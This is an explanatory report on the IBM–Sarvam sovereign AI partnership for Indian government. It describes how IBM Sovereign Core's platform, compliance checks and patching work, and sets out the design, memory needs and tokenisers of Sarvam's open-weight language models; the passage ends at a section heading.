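# The IBM and Sarvam partnership on sovereign AI for Indian government

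## What IBM and Sarvam announced

On 31 July 2026 IBM, the American technology company, and Sarvam, an AI company in Bengaluru, announced a partnership to bring what they call sovereign AI to Indian government. IBM contributes Sovereign Core, software for running applications and AI on machines that the customer controls. Sarvam contributes language, speech and reasoning models that it trained in India. The companies plan to demonstrate and pilot systems that combine these parts. The intended customers are governments, public bodies and regulated enterprises such as banks and insurers. Both companies give the example of a citizen who phones a government service, speaks in their own language, and claims a benefit or settles a complaint.

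### The two companies

IBM has its headquarters in Armonk, New York, and sells software, consulting and computer hardware to large organisations. It has a long history in India. In Business Standard's interview *Vigilance, not pause, answer to AI risks* (2026), Sandip Patel, who runs IBM's business in India and South Asia, pointed to its part in creating YONO, the State Bank of India's digital platform. IBM put Sovereign Core on general sale on 5 May 2026, less than three months before the Sarvam announcement (IBM, 2026). CRN's *IBM Think 2026 Showcases Agentic AI And Sovereign Cloud Strategy* counts it among the biggest news of the company's annual conference.

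Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in 2023 and kept 38.44 per cent of it after the latest funding round, according to Venture Intelligence's *PE-VC Fund Investments*. That round valued the company at $1.5 billion. HCLTech, a large Indian IT services firm, invested $150 million for a 10.46 per cent stake, according to Sharma and Goel's *Why Sarvam's unicorn round is a test case* (2026). Nvidia, the American chipmaker, and three other investors added $74 million in August, according to Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI* (2026). Sarvam's products include two language models, Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B, and models that transcribe speech, read text aloud and digitise documents. Sarvam's *Announcing Series B* (2026) reports more than 2 million conversations a day on the company's platform, and says its voice agents had collected data from 17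 million farmers for the agriculture ministry. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how many callers got what they needed. In October 2026 Sarvam also signed a memorandum on AI projects with the joint headquarters of India's army, navy and air force, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026).

### Sovereign AI and why a government might want it

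Sovereign AI is AI that a country or organisation can run, govern and keep running under its own authority. The idea grew out of data residency, the requirement that data be stored in a given country, but it requires much more than local storage. A department can store every record in Mumbai and still depend on a foreign company to answer each query, hold the administrator passwords and decide when the software changes.

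IBM divides sovereignty into four kinds of control: over how people operate the system, the data, the technology (so that the customer can change suppliers), and where models run and who governs their answers. It also describes a sovereign boundary within which data, models, encryption keys, logs and administration are meant to stay. In its introduction to Sovereign Core, IBM defines this boundary as free of any reliance on "external control planes or foreign legal authority". (A control plane is the software administrators use to create, configure, update and remove everything else on a platform.) This is a demanding standard for an IBM product because IBM is subject to American law.

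Seven weeks before the partnership, the US Commerce Department gave India a concrete reason to care about sovereign AI. It used export controls to bar the American AI company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic concluded that it had to switch the models off for everyone. It announced the shutdown on 12 June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. India was Anthropic's second-largest market, and the IT company TCS had recently agreed to equip 50,000 employees with Anthropic's models, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally*.

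Data residency would not have helped any of those customers. A copy of a model on a machine they controlled would have helped, because nobody can withdraw such a copy by closing an account. But the episode supports a weaker conclusion than some commentators wanted. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, and a government that fears a cut-off could download a model that a foreign company has released for others to run. The fear of losing access is therefore a reason to run models domestically, but not yet a reason to train them domestically.

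The Indian government has other arguments for training models in India. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a note from its Press Information Bureau, says that models need Indian languages, local data and Indian conditions in their training to be useful in public services, and that home-built models protect the country's "strategic autonomy". Tests can settle the first claim, language by language, while the second is a political judgement about which dependencies matter.

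The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission pays for much of this, with a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million) for computing power, home-built models, data, start-ups and adoption. It chose Sarvam as one of 12 organisations to build Indian foundation models, with funding and computing power that PIB values at ₹246.72 crore.

As Sharma and Goel point out, training and serving large models takes expensive processors, and private customers will compare Sarvam's models with the best closed models and with free ones that keep improving. A ministry may accept a weaker model for the sake of control, but a bank probably won't unless its regulator leaves it little choice.

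### What the companies committed to

The fullest statement of the partnership is the press release that IBM (2026) published on 31 July. The customers it has in view are central and state governments, public sector organisations and regulated enterprises across India. It names four uses:

- citizen services, such as access to a benefit
- grievance redressal, the usual Indian term for handling people's complaints
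- document processing
- administrative workflows, the routine internal steps of an office

Voice matters most for the first two, which serve members of the public. The third is closer to Sarvam's existing work. In June, the company said customers were using its document model to digitise more than 35 million pages, including insurance forms and old land records.

IBM also lists four activities. The partners will run "innovation pilots", which are trials with real organisations. They will also produce solution accelerators (partly finished software that customers adapt), give technical advice and share knowledge. All four activities either come before a working public service or help someone else build one. The list does not include running and supporting such a service long term.

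Much of this work is to take place at the IBM GovTech AI Innovation Center in Lucknow, the capital of Uttar Pradesh, which is to serve as a joint "incubation and demonstration hub". Departments and companies can try out systems there and work through the technical, operational and governance problems of moving from a trial to daily use. IBM opened the centre before the partnership, on 22 February 2026, with the state's chief minister, Yogi Adityanath, and signed two memorandums with his government at the opening (IBM, 2026). One covers AI uses that the state's IT department will develop through the centre, and the other covers an AI literacy programme for pupils in grades 6 to 12. Uttar Pradesh therefore seems a likely first customer for a joint pilot, though IBM has not named it as one.

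The verbs in the release vary a lot in strength. The companies "will work together to demonstrate and pilot" technologies, a modest commitment that an outsider could check after a year. IBM also writes that the two will "power" the four uses and that this "ensures accelerated delivery" of multilingual voice services "at scale", but it gives no number or date for that scale, so nobody could show that the companies had missed it. The services at scale are best read as the hope that motivates the pilots. Sriram Raghavan, who heads IBM's software business in India, was more careful in his own quotation, saying "we aim to help organizations operationalize sovereign AI".

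IBM promised only to demonstrate and pilot technologies with Sarvam, and the news agency IANS used the same verbs. Entrepreneur India's *IBM and Sarvam Partner to Develop Sovereign AI Solutions* (2026) says the two companies agreed to "jointly develop and pilot" technologies, which suggests they will build a new product together. IBM's own wording supports that reading in one place, where it calls the two companies' technologies a "combined offering" and "purpose-built" for the public sector. But IBM did not name the offering or say how to order it.

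### What they left out

IBM gave no price, customer or timetable. It also did not say how much either company would spend, or what kind of agreement, if any, they had signed. As of 23 November 2026, IBM's *Announcements*, its list of Indian press releases, included no second release about Sarvam.

IBM did not say which Sarvam models the pilots would use, mentioning only "reasoning models" and language and voice AI. The choice of model largely determines the cost of the hardware. Sarvam says its 30B model runs on consumer hardware. The 105B model has three and a half times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and all of them have to sit in memory while it runs. Without knowing which model a pilot will use, a department cannot estimate whether it needs one modest server or a rack of expensive processors.

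The release also does not mention exclusivity, but the companies' other dealings make it very unlikely. In May, the French company Mistral became the first model maker to certify its models for Sovereign Core. IBM has also worked since 2025 with BharatGen, another Indian model builder, and in February IBM (2026) joined BharatGen, the cloud company NxtGen and the government of Andhra Pradesh in a plan for a sovereign AI framework in Telugu and other regional languages. Sarvam has a partner programme, Sarvam Circle, whose members include HCLTech. HCLTech's statement for the programme, on a page by Sarvam, describes combining its own AI products with Sarvam's models for companies and "government entities in India and beyond", the same customers that IBM is after. An Indian department could quite possibly use Sarvam's models without IBM software, or run another developer's models on IBM's platform.

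### Who supplies the machines

On its undated page about the partnership, Sarvam writes that IBM brings "enterprise-grade sovereign compute and platform capabilities". In the industry, "compute" means processors and the capacity to run things on them, so a reader would take this to mean that IBM supplies the hardware.

IBM's own descriptions, however, suggest that Sovereign Core is sold without hardware. In its account of the general release, IBM writes that the customer provides the processors, storage and network. The trade site SiliconANGLE (2026) calls the product a "software-only stack", and IBM's current product page offers "infrastructure choice". In an interview with theCUBE, Priya Srinivasan of IBM Software described it as hardware-agnostic but also mentioned turnkey options through partners. Customers may therefore be able to buy machines and software together, with the machines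 coming from a third company.

IBM's release quotes Pratyush Kumar as saying that Sovereign Core gives governments "an AI-ready technology foundation they control", but Sarvam's page has "infrastructure they control" in the same sentence. Sarvam's page also gives Sriram Raghavan's surname as Raghuraman and prints a different quotation from him. The page looks like loosely edited marketing, so where the accounts differ, IBM's is the better guide to what IBM sells. Most likely, IBM supplies software and the customer has to obtain the machines.

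A ministry could use its own data centre, if it has one, or rent computing capacity. IBM (2026) announced in May that it intended to bring Sovereign Core to Shakti Cloud, a service of the Indian company Yotta that rents out graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. IBM is also working with NxtGen on Sovereign Core. Sarvam has separate plans with Indian states, which it describes as computing capacity for public systems at national scale. PIB lists a 50-megawatt AI centre in Odisha and a 20-megawatt one in Tamil Nadu. Neither company tied any of these sites to the July announcement.

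The gap matters for two reasons. AI processors are expensive, so a department can learn little about what a service will cost from a quotation that leaves them out. Whoever owns the building and the machines can also shut the machines down, whatever the software on them allows. If a cloud company owns the machines, the department's control depends partly on its contract with that company.

### The layers of the system

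A public service of the kind the partners describe has four layers, each resting on the one below it. From the bottom up:

| Layer | What it does | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Processors, storage and network equipment in a data centre | Not stated; probably the customer or a cloud company |
| Platform | Runs the software above it, controls who has access, holds the encryption keys and keeps the logs | IBM, with Sovereign Core |
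| Models | Turn speech into text, work out an answer, speak it aloud, read documents | Sarvam |
| Application | Answers the phone, follows the department's procedure, looks up and files records | Not stated |

When a citizen calls with a complaint, the application answers and sends the audio to a speech model, which converts it to text. A language model identifies the request and drafts a reply, and another speech model reads the reply aloud. The hardware runs the models, while the platform controls which models and records the application may use and keeps a log of what happened.

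The two companies have said least about the application layer, where much of the work in government lies because every department has its own forms, databases and rules about who may decide what. IBM has since announced Bharat Core to fill part of that gap. Bharat Core, which Patel described to the Press Trust of India in October, is a set of 20 to 25 tools and connectors on top of Sovereign Core that link it to Indian systems such as Aadhaar, the national identity number. A connector can fetch a record, but somebody still has to write down what the department should do with a complaint and answer for the system's mistakes.

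## How IBM Sovereign Core works

IBM announced Sovereign Core on 15 January 2026, planned a technical preview for February and put the product on general sale on 5 May. It assembled the platform mostly from programs that it and its subsidiary Red Hat already sold, and gave them a common portal and a catalogue of services. The division of labour between IBM and the customer is newer. In Fierce Network's *IBM drills down to the core of the sovereign AI problem*, Will Streit, a vice president at IBM Software, explained that IBM supplies the software, and the customer operates it or hires a local company to do so.

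### The parts

Most of the platform runs in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs, so that it behaves the same way on any machine and stays separate from other programs there. A large service can use hundreds of containers. Kubernetes, a free open-source program, decides which machine in a group, or cluster, runs each container and replaces those that crash. Red Hat OpenShift is a commercial version of Kubernetes with support, security settings and an administrator's console. Because Sovereign Core runs on OpenShift, it works on the same range of hardware. "Anything that Red Hat runs on, this runs on," Streit told Fierce Network.

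Several sources together identify the main components of Sovereign Core, which no single IBM document lists clearly. Red Hat names its own contributions. TechTarget's *IBM prepares hybrid cloud twist for sovereign AI* adds Vault and the compliance software to the list, and Cloud Native Now's *IBM Adds Sovereign Core Platform Based on Red Hat OpenShift* adds the sign-in system. IBM's version 1.1 manual describes the image store and the storage options.

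| Part | Job |
|---|---|
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux | Operating system on each machine |
| Red Hat OpenShift | Runs containers and virtual machines across the cluster |
| Red Hat Ansible | Automates set-up work |
| Red Hat AI | Runs the AI models |
| Red Hat Quay | Stores the packaged programs from which containers start |
| Ceph or Fusion | Spreads stored data across many disks |
| HashiCorp Vault | Holds encryption keys and passwords |
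| IBM Verify | Checks who users are and what they may do |
| Compliance Center | Compares the system with rules and keeps the evidence |
| Portal and catalogue | Let staff request services without writing commands |

IBM's four kinds of sovereignty depend on different components in this list. Operational sovereignty comes from the control plane. Data sovereignty, which IBM defines as control over data "at rest, in use, and in motion", depends mostly on Vault, Verify and the storage system. AI sovereignty depends on the inference software, which runs a trained model to produce an answer, and on the gateway in front of it.

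Technology sovereignty, the freedom to change suppliers, depends on Kubernetes being a common standard. CNCF (2026), the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, explained in June that a program written for one standard cluster can move to another without a rewrite. A department could therefore move its applications off Sovereign Core fairly easily. Moving its user accounts, access policies and compliance records would probably take much more work, because those are stored in the parts that IBM added around OpenShift.

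### Who runs the control plane

OpenShift has its own control plane, with four main programs (Red Hat, 2026). The API server receives every command. A database called etcd records what should be running and with which settings. The scheduler assigns each new container to a machine, and the controller manager continually compares the cluster's actual state with the recorded one and corrects any differences. Sovereign Core's portal gives staff a simpler way to direct these programs. Anyone with full administrator rights over the API server can start or stop any program in the cluster and can usually read its settings and passwords.

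In an ordinary public cloud, the provider runs this machinery and can refuse a customer's requests or close the account. Giving the customer the encryption keys solves only part of the problem. Techzine describes a service on IBM's own public cloud in which only the customer holds the keys, in certified hardware, so even IBM cannot decrypt the data. But IBM still runs that cloud and could presumably stop the customer's workloads.

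Sovereign Core's control plane runs inside the customer's boundary. IBM describes this as sovereignty "enforced architecturally, not contractually". If the platform works as described, that is a fair claim about IBM's own role, because IBM would have no console from which to switch off a department's cluster. It is less true when a local cloud company operates the platform for the department, which IBM also allows, because the department then depends on a contract with that company.

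In August, CNCF (2026) published questions that auditors ask about systems like this. One is whether a team could keep its system running, rebuild it and move it elsewhere if the vendor's hosted service disappeared tomorrow. Sovereign Core should keep running, since nothing in its design needs IBM to answer each request. Rebuilding it is harder. The manual's set-up chapter covers obtaining two entitlement keys, one from IBM and one from Red Hat, so a department would want to keep its own copies of the installers and know what those keys control.

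Another question is whether anyone outside the boundary can reach the keys, the cluster's state or an administrator's password. With any product, the answer depends on how the customer sets it up.

### One department's route through the platform

Suppose a state government has installed Sovereign Core and its pensions department wants a language model to summarise applications. The manual divides the people involved into three roles: system owners, who run the whole platform; tenant owners, who run one organisation's share of it; and compliance officers. In this example, the state's IT agency would be the system owner and the pensions department would be a tenant.

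The system owner begins by creating the tenant. The control plane stores the tenant's name, owner and settings inside the boundary, where the system owner can see them but other tenants should not be able to. How well the platform keeps tenants apart depends on how much they share. A cheap arrangement gives each department a labelled area of one cluster, and all departments share one control plane. CNCF's June article recommends giving each tenant or regulated workload its own cluster, running on a small number of underlying clusters. IBM's manual mentions tenant clusters, so Sovereign Core offers at least some of this stronger separation.

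Separate clusters used to be wasteful because each needed dedicated machines for its control plane. OpenShift's hosted control planes feature now runs many control planes as ordinary containers on one management cluster. Red Hat lists among its benefits lower cost and less risk of leaking one cluster's credentials to another's users. Sovereign Core may well use this feature. If it does, the pensions department and the police could have separate clusters but both depend on whoever administers the management cluster.

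Next the system owner sets a quota that limits the processors, memory and storage the department may use. The platform meters use, and the system owner can retrieve the figures and charge the department for its share. The system owner could tell from these figures how busy the department is, though presumably not what it asked the model.

Staff then need accounts. Verify stores their identities and roles within the boundary, and the manual covers passkeys and other second checks at sign-in. It also explains how to connect a department's existing sign-in system. This is convenient, but if a foreign cloud company hosts that system, the company gains some control over who can sign in, which weakens the boundary.

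Vault stores secrets such as encryption keys, which scramble stored data, and API keys, which act as passwords for programs. It releases a secret only to a user or program that its policies allow. Vault's administrators can change those policies, however, so it matters who they are. If the state's IT agency administers Vault for every tenant, the pensions department, for example, has to trust its own government's technicians instead of a foreign vendor. Most departments would probably accept that, but a court or an audit office might not.

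A language model has to work on readable text, so an application that is encrypted on disk is readable in the machine's memory while the model summarises it. An administrator with full control of that machine could in principle copy it. Intel, one of IBM's partners, promotes a processor feature called TDX that protects data in use. IBM's definition of data sovereignty includes data in use, but a department that wants protection from its own administrators probably has to buy machines with such a feature and turn it on.

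Once accounts and keys are in place, the tenant owner can order services from the catalogue. Version 1.1 offers clusters, virtual machines, AI inference, AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) and custom services that the customer adds. It also offers a PostgreSQL database, but the manual marks this as a technical preview, which usually means a feature isn't ready for important work. A benefits system needs a database from the first day, so a department using that version would have been wise to bring its own. The platform sets up each service from a standard template and stores its data in the shared storage system. The tenant's staff can reach that data, and the storage administrators may be able to as well, depending on how the keys are set up.

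An AI model also needs graphics processors (GPUs). According to IBM's guidance for watsonx.ai, a related product, the number depends on the model's size, the length of text it must handle at once, and the precision with which it stores its parameters. The Sovereign Core manual includes instructions for partitioning GPUs so that several small jobs can share one. This could save a department with a light load a lot of money.

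The department can now deploy the model. Quay stores the packaged software that will run it. Red Hat explains that every Quay repository belongs to a user or an organisation, and that an organisation can give its teams access to all its repositories or only to particular ones. The platform loads the model's parameters onto the GPUs, and a program such as vLLM, an open-source tool for running language models efficiently, starts to accept requests. The department keeps its applications private from the model's maker, but the model now runs on machines the maker does not control, so a company that keeps its best model secret may hesitate to hand over a copy.

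Finally, the tenant owner opens access through a gateway, a program that sits between applications and the model. The department's application sends a request with its API key. The gateway checks whether that key may use the model and, if so, passes the request on and returns the answer. In IBM's January description, tools and "knowledge sources", such as a collection of pension rules, are also behind gateways, so an administrator can let an application read the rules but not everybody's records.

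The platform keeps a log of its activity. Sachin Prasad, who works on product management for AI and data at IBM, said in SiliconANGLE's *IBM launches cloud platform tuned for digital sovereignty requirements* (2026) that it would monitor "the tokens going in and out". A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes at one step. Prasad did not say whether the log would hold the text itself or only the number of tokens. Token counts can support billing, but reviewing a disputed answer requires the text. Logging the text would create a second store of citizens' private details, which would need its own access limits and deletion date. IBM's later promise of traceable "model execution and decisions" suggests that the log will include the text.

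### How the platform produces compliance evidence

A regulator may want proof that a department encrypts its data or limits administrator access. Traditionally, staff collect screenshots and documents before each audit. Sovereign Core is meant to gather much of this evidence as the system runs and to keep it inside the boundary.

The compliance centre starts from a library of rules. IBM counted more than 160 preloaded frameworks and templates in May, and IBM's *Continuous compliance* now gives more than 200. Many of these overlap. Nearly every security standard requires encryption, for example. The compliance centre therefore maps them to shared controls, so one piece of evidence can count towards several frameworks. The frameworks that IBM and Red Hat name are mainly European, American or international. Customers can add their own, and an Indian department may well have to.

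Some controls become technical checks that a program can run. The manual has instructions for scanning OpenShift and Red Hat Enterprise Linux against checklists from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit organisation. One check from the OpenShift list could go like this:

1. *The rule.* A security standard requires the department to protect passwords and keys in storage. The compliance centre links this requirement to a control on encryption.
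2. *The check.* The CIS checklist makes the rule concrete. The API server must encrypt secrets before it writes them to etcd, and one OpenShift setting turns this on and names the method.
3. *The scan.* A scanner reads the setting and compares it with the permitted values.
4. *The record.* The scanner reports a pass. The compliance centre imports the result and files it as evidence for the control.
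5. *The drift.* Some weeks later an engineer turns encryption off while tracing a fault and forgets to restore it. The next scan fails, and the compliance centre shows the gap. After the engineer corrects the setting, another scan passes, and an auditor can see roughly how long the gap lasted.

This is an improvement on a folder of screenshots. Jason Andersen of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy told Fierce Network that audits take a lot of time and money and that anything to simplify them would be a big benefit. He said this in January, before the product was on sale, so his remark supports the idea but isn't evidence of how well IBM carried it out.

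"Continuous" monitoring can still miss changes between scans, because each scan records a setting only at one moment. If the scanner runs every night, an engineer could turn encryption off at nine in the morning and back on at five without failing a check. According to SiliconANGLE, the platform also logs changes, so someone who reads the log or sets an alert could catch this.

Many compliance rules cover things that software can't check. A program can test whether administrators must use a second form of verification at sign-in, but not whether a manager had a good reason to make someone an administrator. IBM's *Continuous compliance evidence* therefore combines automated checks with "user-reviewed evidence and attestations". An attestation is a signed statement that something is true, and its reliability depends on how careful the signer was. A dashboard that shows every rule as met could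 mix the two kinds of evidence, so an auditor should ask which results came from automated checks.

The evidence also comes from the system under inspection, and its operators have a great deal of power over that system. Red Hat writes that the platform verifies attestations cryptographically, which can expose later tampering with a signed record but does little to catch a record that was false when it was signed. A careful government could send copies of the logs to an audit office whose staff have no rights on the platform.

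The biggest limit is that these checks don't show whether the model's answers are correct. For example, the pensions model could miss a line about military service in an application and report that a widow does not qualify. Every check would still pass if the approved model ran on the approved machine, the gateway checked the right key and the log was accurate. The logs make such mistakes easier to find, but somebody still has to compare a sample of answers with the pension rules, and the department has to decide how many mistakes it will tolerate.

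IBM's own control framework may cover AI sovereignty least. The framework's section of the version 1.1 manual has pages for technical, data and operational sovereignty, but none for AI sovereignty, the fourth kind IBM lists. IBM may have placed AI controls under the other headings, or added them since. A buyer should ask which checks apply to the models themselves.

### Bringing in an outside model

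Models on the platform can come from IBM, from partners through the catalogue, or from the customer. IBM supports models that are "out of the box or customer-supplied", and in January Prasad expected the company to include Granite, its own family of models.

The catalogue contains what IBM describes as pre-vetted software from IBM, other companies and open-source projects. IBM's *Sovereign Core Catalog* invites customers to inspect and scan the offerings in a public repository. Scanning is useful for ordinary software because a scanner can compare a package's components with lists of known flaws. It is much less useful for the model, which is mostly a very large file of numbers. A scanner can't tell from them whether the model understands Marathi or gives sound advice about pensions.

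IBM's May list of 11 catalogue partners, which included AMD, Dell, HCL, MongoDB and Mistral, came out before the Sarvam partnership and did not include Sarvam. The catalogue's front page and the current product page don't mention Sarvam either. This may not matter for a pilot, since a department that lawfully holds a copy of a Sarvam model could install it as a customer-supplied model. A listing would mainly save work, because somebody would already have tested that the model runs on the platform, and the department would know whom to contact if it fails.

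IBM's wording about where models run has also become more cautious. In January it wrote that inference and agents "run locally", but in May it wrote that model execution "can be directed to occur locally", which means the operator has to arrange it. An application with an open route to the internet could still send a citizen's question to a foreign model, so the department would need to block such routes and test that the blocks work. Andersen saw an advantage in being able to control this at deployment, before a model has generated anything.

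### The work of running it

This control requires a lot of work from the customer. Rick Villars, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told TechTarget that cloud providers sell a standardised service and handle its operational problems, whereas with IBM's product "you've actually got to run the thing". He also told CIO Dive that Sovereign Core is less comprehensive than a full suite of cloud services. He still liked it as a standard building block for organisations that need similar but isolated systems in several places.

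Streit told TechTarget that customers could install Sovereign Core with a single click and have it running in as little as a day, and IBM repeats the one-day figure in its marketing. No independent test supports that figure. The manual suggests that much of the work comes before installation. Its preparation chapters cover a checklist of prerequisites, a tool to run before installing, internet naming and storage planning. One day may be realistic for a trained team with suitable machines already in place, but a department that still has to buy its GPUs should allow months.

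IBM says a central team can run "thousands of cores and hundreds of nodes" from one control plane (a node is one machine in a cluster). This is plausible because OpenShift is a mature product, but IBM has given no example of a Sovereign Core customer operating at that scale or achieving the lower compliance costs it promises.

After installation, the team has to plan storage, renew certificates, and make and test backups. A full disk can stop a service. Certificates are small files that machines use to prove their identity to each other, and connections fail when one expires. The manual has a group of pages on finding and replacing them, some with automated workflows. A backup of the applications is of little use if the encryption keys were lost with the original machines, so the team has to protect Vault's contents separately and keep them somewhere safe.

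Patching may be the heaviest duty. On 28 August 2026 IBM published a security bulletin listing 34 flaws that affect Sovereign Core versions 1.0 and 1.1. They came from open-source components such as the PostgreSQL database, the Django web framework and the OpenSSL encryption library. Two scored 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Another, in the container software Moby, could let a malicious container overwrite files on its host machine, breaking the kind of separation that tenants rely on.

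A long list like this is normal for a large bundle of software, and it is better that IBM publishes it. The severity scores describe each component in general, and some of the flaws may be hard to exploit inside Sovereign Core. But IBM offered no workaround, and its fix was to install version 1.2, the third version in less than four months of general sale. In a public cloud, the provider's engineers would handle most of an upgrade like that. With Sovereign Core, the state's own team must read the bulletin, test the new version with its applications, choose a time when citizens can do without the service, and be ready to reverse the upgrade if something breaks.

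Updating is slower on an air-gapped installation, which has no connection to outside networks. IBM distributes new versions through its own online registry, so someone must download them elsewhere, check that they are genuine and carry them to the installation. Until then, the known flaws remain. The isolation keeps many attackers out, but it doesn't protect against careless or malicious insiders. A department therefore needs engineers who know OpenShift, Vault and GPUs, or a local company that has them. IBM sells specialist support for Sovereign Core from staff legally authorised to work in the customer's region, but so far it lists only the European Union as an eligible region.

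## Sarvam's language models

A department that installs Sovereign Core still needs a model to run on it. Sarvam's two main language models, Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, are named for their approximate size in billions of parameters. Sarvam launched both on 18 February 2026 (Padmanabhan, 2026, *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models*). It soon put the weights (files that hold the parameters) online, making them open-weight models that anyone can download and run. On 22 November, Sarvam released better weights for the larger model, called Sarvam-105B-1711. Most published test results are for earlier versions.

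### The models on offer

| | Sarvam-30B | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 32 billion | 106 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 2.4 billion | 10.3 billion |
| Training data | 16 trillion tokens | 12 trillion tokens |
| Context window | 32,000 or 65,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

Most of these figures come from Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* and its card for the larger model, *Sarvam-105B*. Padmanabhan puts the smaller model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) at 32,000 tokens, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis puts it at 65,000. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*, gives 160,000 for the November version of the 105B, though Sarvam's hosted service still has a limit of 128,000 tokens.

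The training data included computer code, web pages, mathematics and specialised reference material. Sarvam devoted "a substantial portion" of the training to the ten most-spoken Indian languages, and its developer documentation, also titled *Sarvam-105B*, lists those ten and English as supported. Users can write in the native script, in Latin letters or in a mixture of an Indian language and English. On the model card, Sarvam claims strong performance in 22 languages, the number listed in the Eighth Schedule of India's constitution. Santali and Manipuri are among those 22 but not among the ten, so a department that serves their speakers would need to run its own test before relying on the claim.

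The Apache licence lets anyone run the models, change them and sell services based on them without a fee, and Sarvam can't revoke it for copies it has already released. A state government can therefore use the models without a contract with Sarvam.

Sarvam offers the 105B in two forms. The standard form is a reasoning model: by default it writes out intermediate working before it answers, which helps with hard problems but takes time and tokens. The conversational form skips this step and has a 32,000-token window. Sarvam recommends it for voice agents, because a caller would otherwise wait in silence while the model reasoned. In November the company also launched Prism, a model for quick decisions that it built on the 105B and that responds in 44 milliseconds, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*. A model with more than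 a trillion parameters was under way in August, as Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*

### Mixture of experts

Both models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters work on each token. The 105B handles a token roughly like this:

1. The model turns the token into a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from the tokens before it.
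3. A small network called a router scores 128 other networks, the "experts", for this token.
4. The eight experts with the best scores process the token. A ninth, shared expert processes every token.
5. The layer adds up their results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and passes the sum to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.
6. After the last layer, the model chooses the next token of its answer and starts again.

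The name is a bit misleading, because no one assigns the experts subjects such as pensions or Tamil. Their roles develop during training and often make little sense to a human reader. The 30B works in much the same way, but its router picks six experts, and the first of its 19 layers is an ordinary one, according to NVIDIA.

The 105B model uses about a tenth of its parameters for each token, so it does about as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. It still needs enough memory to hold all its parameters, because each layer may use a different eight of its 128 experts for the next token, and a long answer will probably use nearly all the experts. The operator could keep idle experts on a disk and load them when needed, but a disk is hundreds of times slower than a graphics processor's own memory, so the model would spend most of its time loading experts.

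The memory a model needs is its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. At two bytes each, a common precision for released models, 105 billion parameters take up 210 GB. At one byte they take up 105 GB, and Sarvam has published a version in this format, *Sarvam-105B-FP8*. Nvidia's H100 processor has 80 GB, so the two-byte version needs at least three of them and the one-byte version at least two. The 30B model needs about 60 GB at two bytes per parameter, or 30 GB at one.

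The November release includes a version of the larger model that needs much less memory. It uses about half a byte per parameter, takes up 65 GB and fits on a single Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 card with 96 GB, as Kanchwala reported in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Exactly half a byte per parameter would give 53 GB; the file is larger probably because the format also stores scaling factors and keeps some parts at higher precision. A department that wants a pilot may therefore need only one workstation card.

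It would need more for a public service. The remaining 31 GB has to hold cached data for every conversation in progress, which grows with the length of each call and the number of callers. Sarvam chose a compressed form of attention for the 105B partly to keep this cache small. Storing parameters in fewer bytes can also cause some loss of accuracy, so a department should test the compressed version it plans to run.

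### How a tokeniser splits Indian scripts

Before a model reads any text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. To build the tokeniser's vocabulary, developers usually start with single bytes, find the most common adjacent pair in a large sample of text, make that pair a new token, and repeat until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as single tokens. If the sample is mostly English, "pension" will probably be one token and its Hindi equivalent, पेंशन, will be several.

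Indian scripts are also at a disadvantage because the standard way of storing text uses one byte for an English letter and three for a character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The four-word Hindi sentence मेरी पेंशन नहीं आई, "my pension has not come", takes 48 bytes, against 23 for the English. A tokeniser that had learned nothing about Hindi would need 48 tokens for it, one for each byte.

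Real tokenisers do far better, but they vary a lot by language. Gnani, another Indian AI company, tested an existing tokeniser before and after adding Indian vocabulary, and gave the results in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). The original averaged 2.05 tokens per word in Hindi and 4.97 in Malayalam. The extended one averaged 1.66 and 2.77. At those rates the Hindi sentence would shrink from about eight tokens to seven, while four words of Malayalam would shrink from 20 to 11. (Malayalam packs more meaning into a word, so the gap between the languages is partly grammar.)

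Sarvam built its own tokeniser for all 22 of India's scheduled languages. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), a paper by the developers of a competing tokeniser, compared it with others on a standard set of translated sentences. Across languages written in India's related scripts, Sarvam-30B used an average of 2.35 tokens per word, compared with 2.92 for Google's Gemma 3 and 3.37 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

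Models write one token at a time, and hosting companies charge by the token. If two models had the same speed and price per token, this answer would take 30 per cent less time and money with the one that used Sarvam's tokeniser. At these rates, a context window of 128,000 tokens would hold about 54,000 words with Sarvam's tokeniser and 38,000 with OpenAI's.

Sarvam's tokeniser has a real advantage in Indian languages, but other developers can match it. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (November 2026) describes Sarvam's tokeniser as the strongest public one for Indian languages and presents another, Havon, that beats it. With a vocabulary of the same size, Havon needed fewer tokens in 23 of 25 languages, typically 14 per cent fewer. However, a tokeniser is useful only with a model trained on its tokens.

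### What "trained from scratch in India" covers

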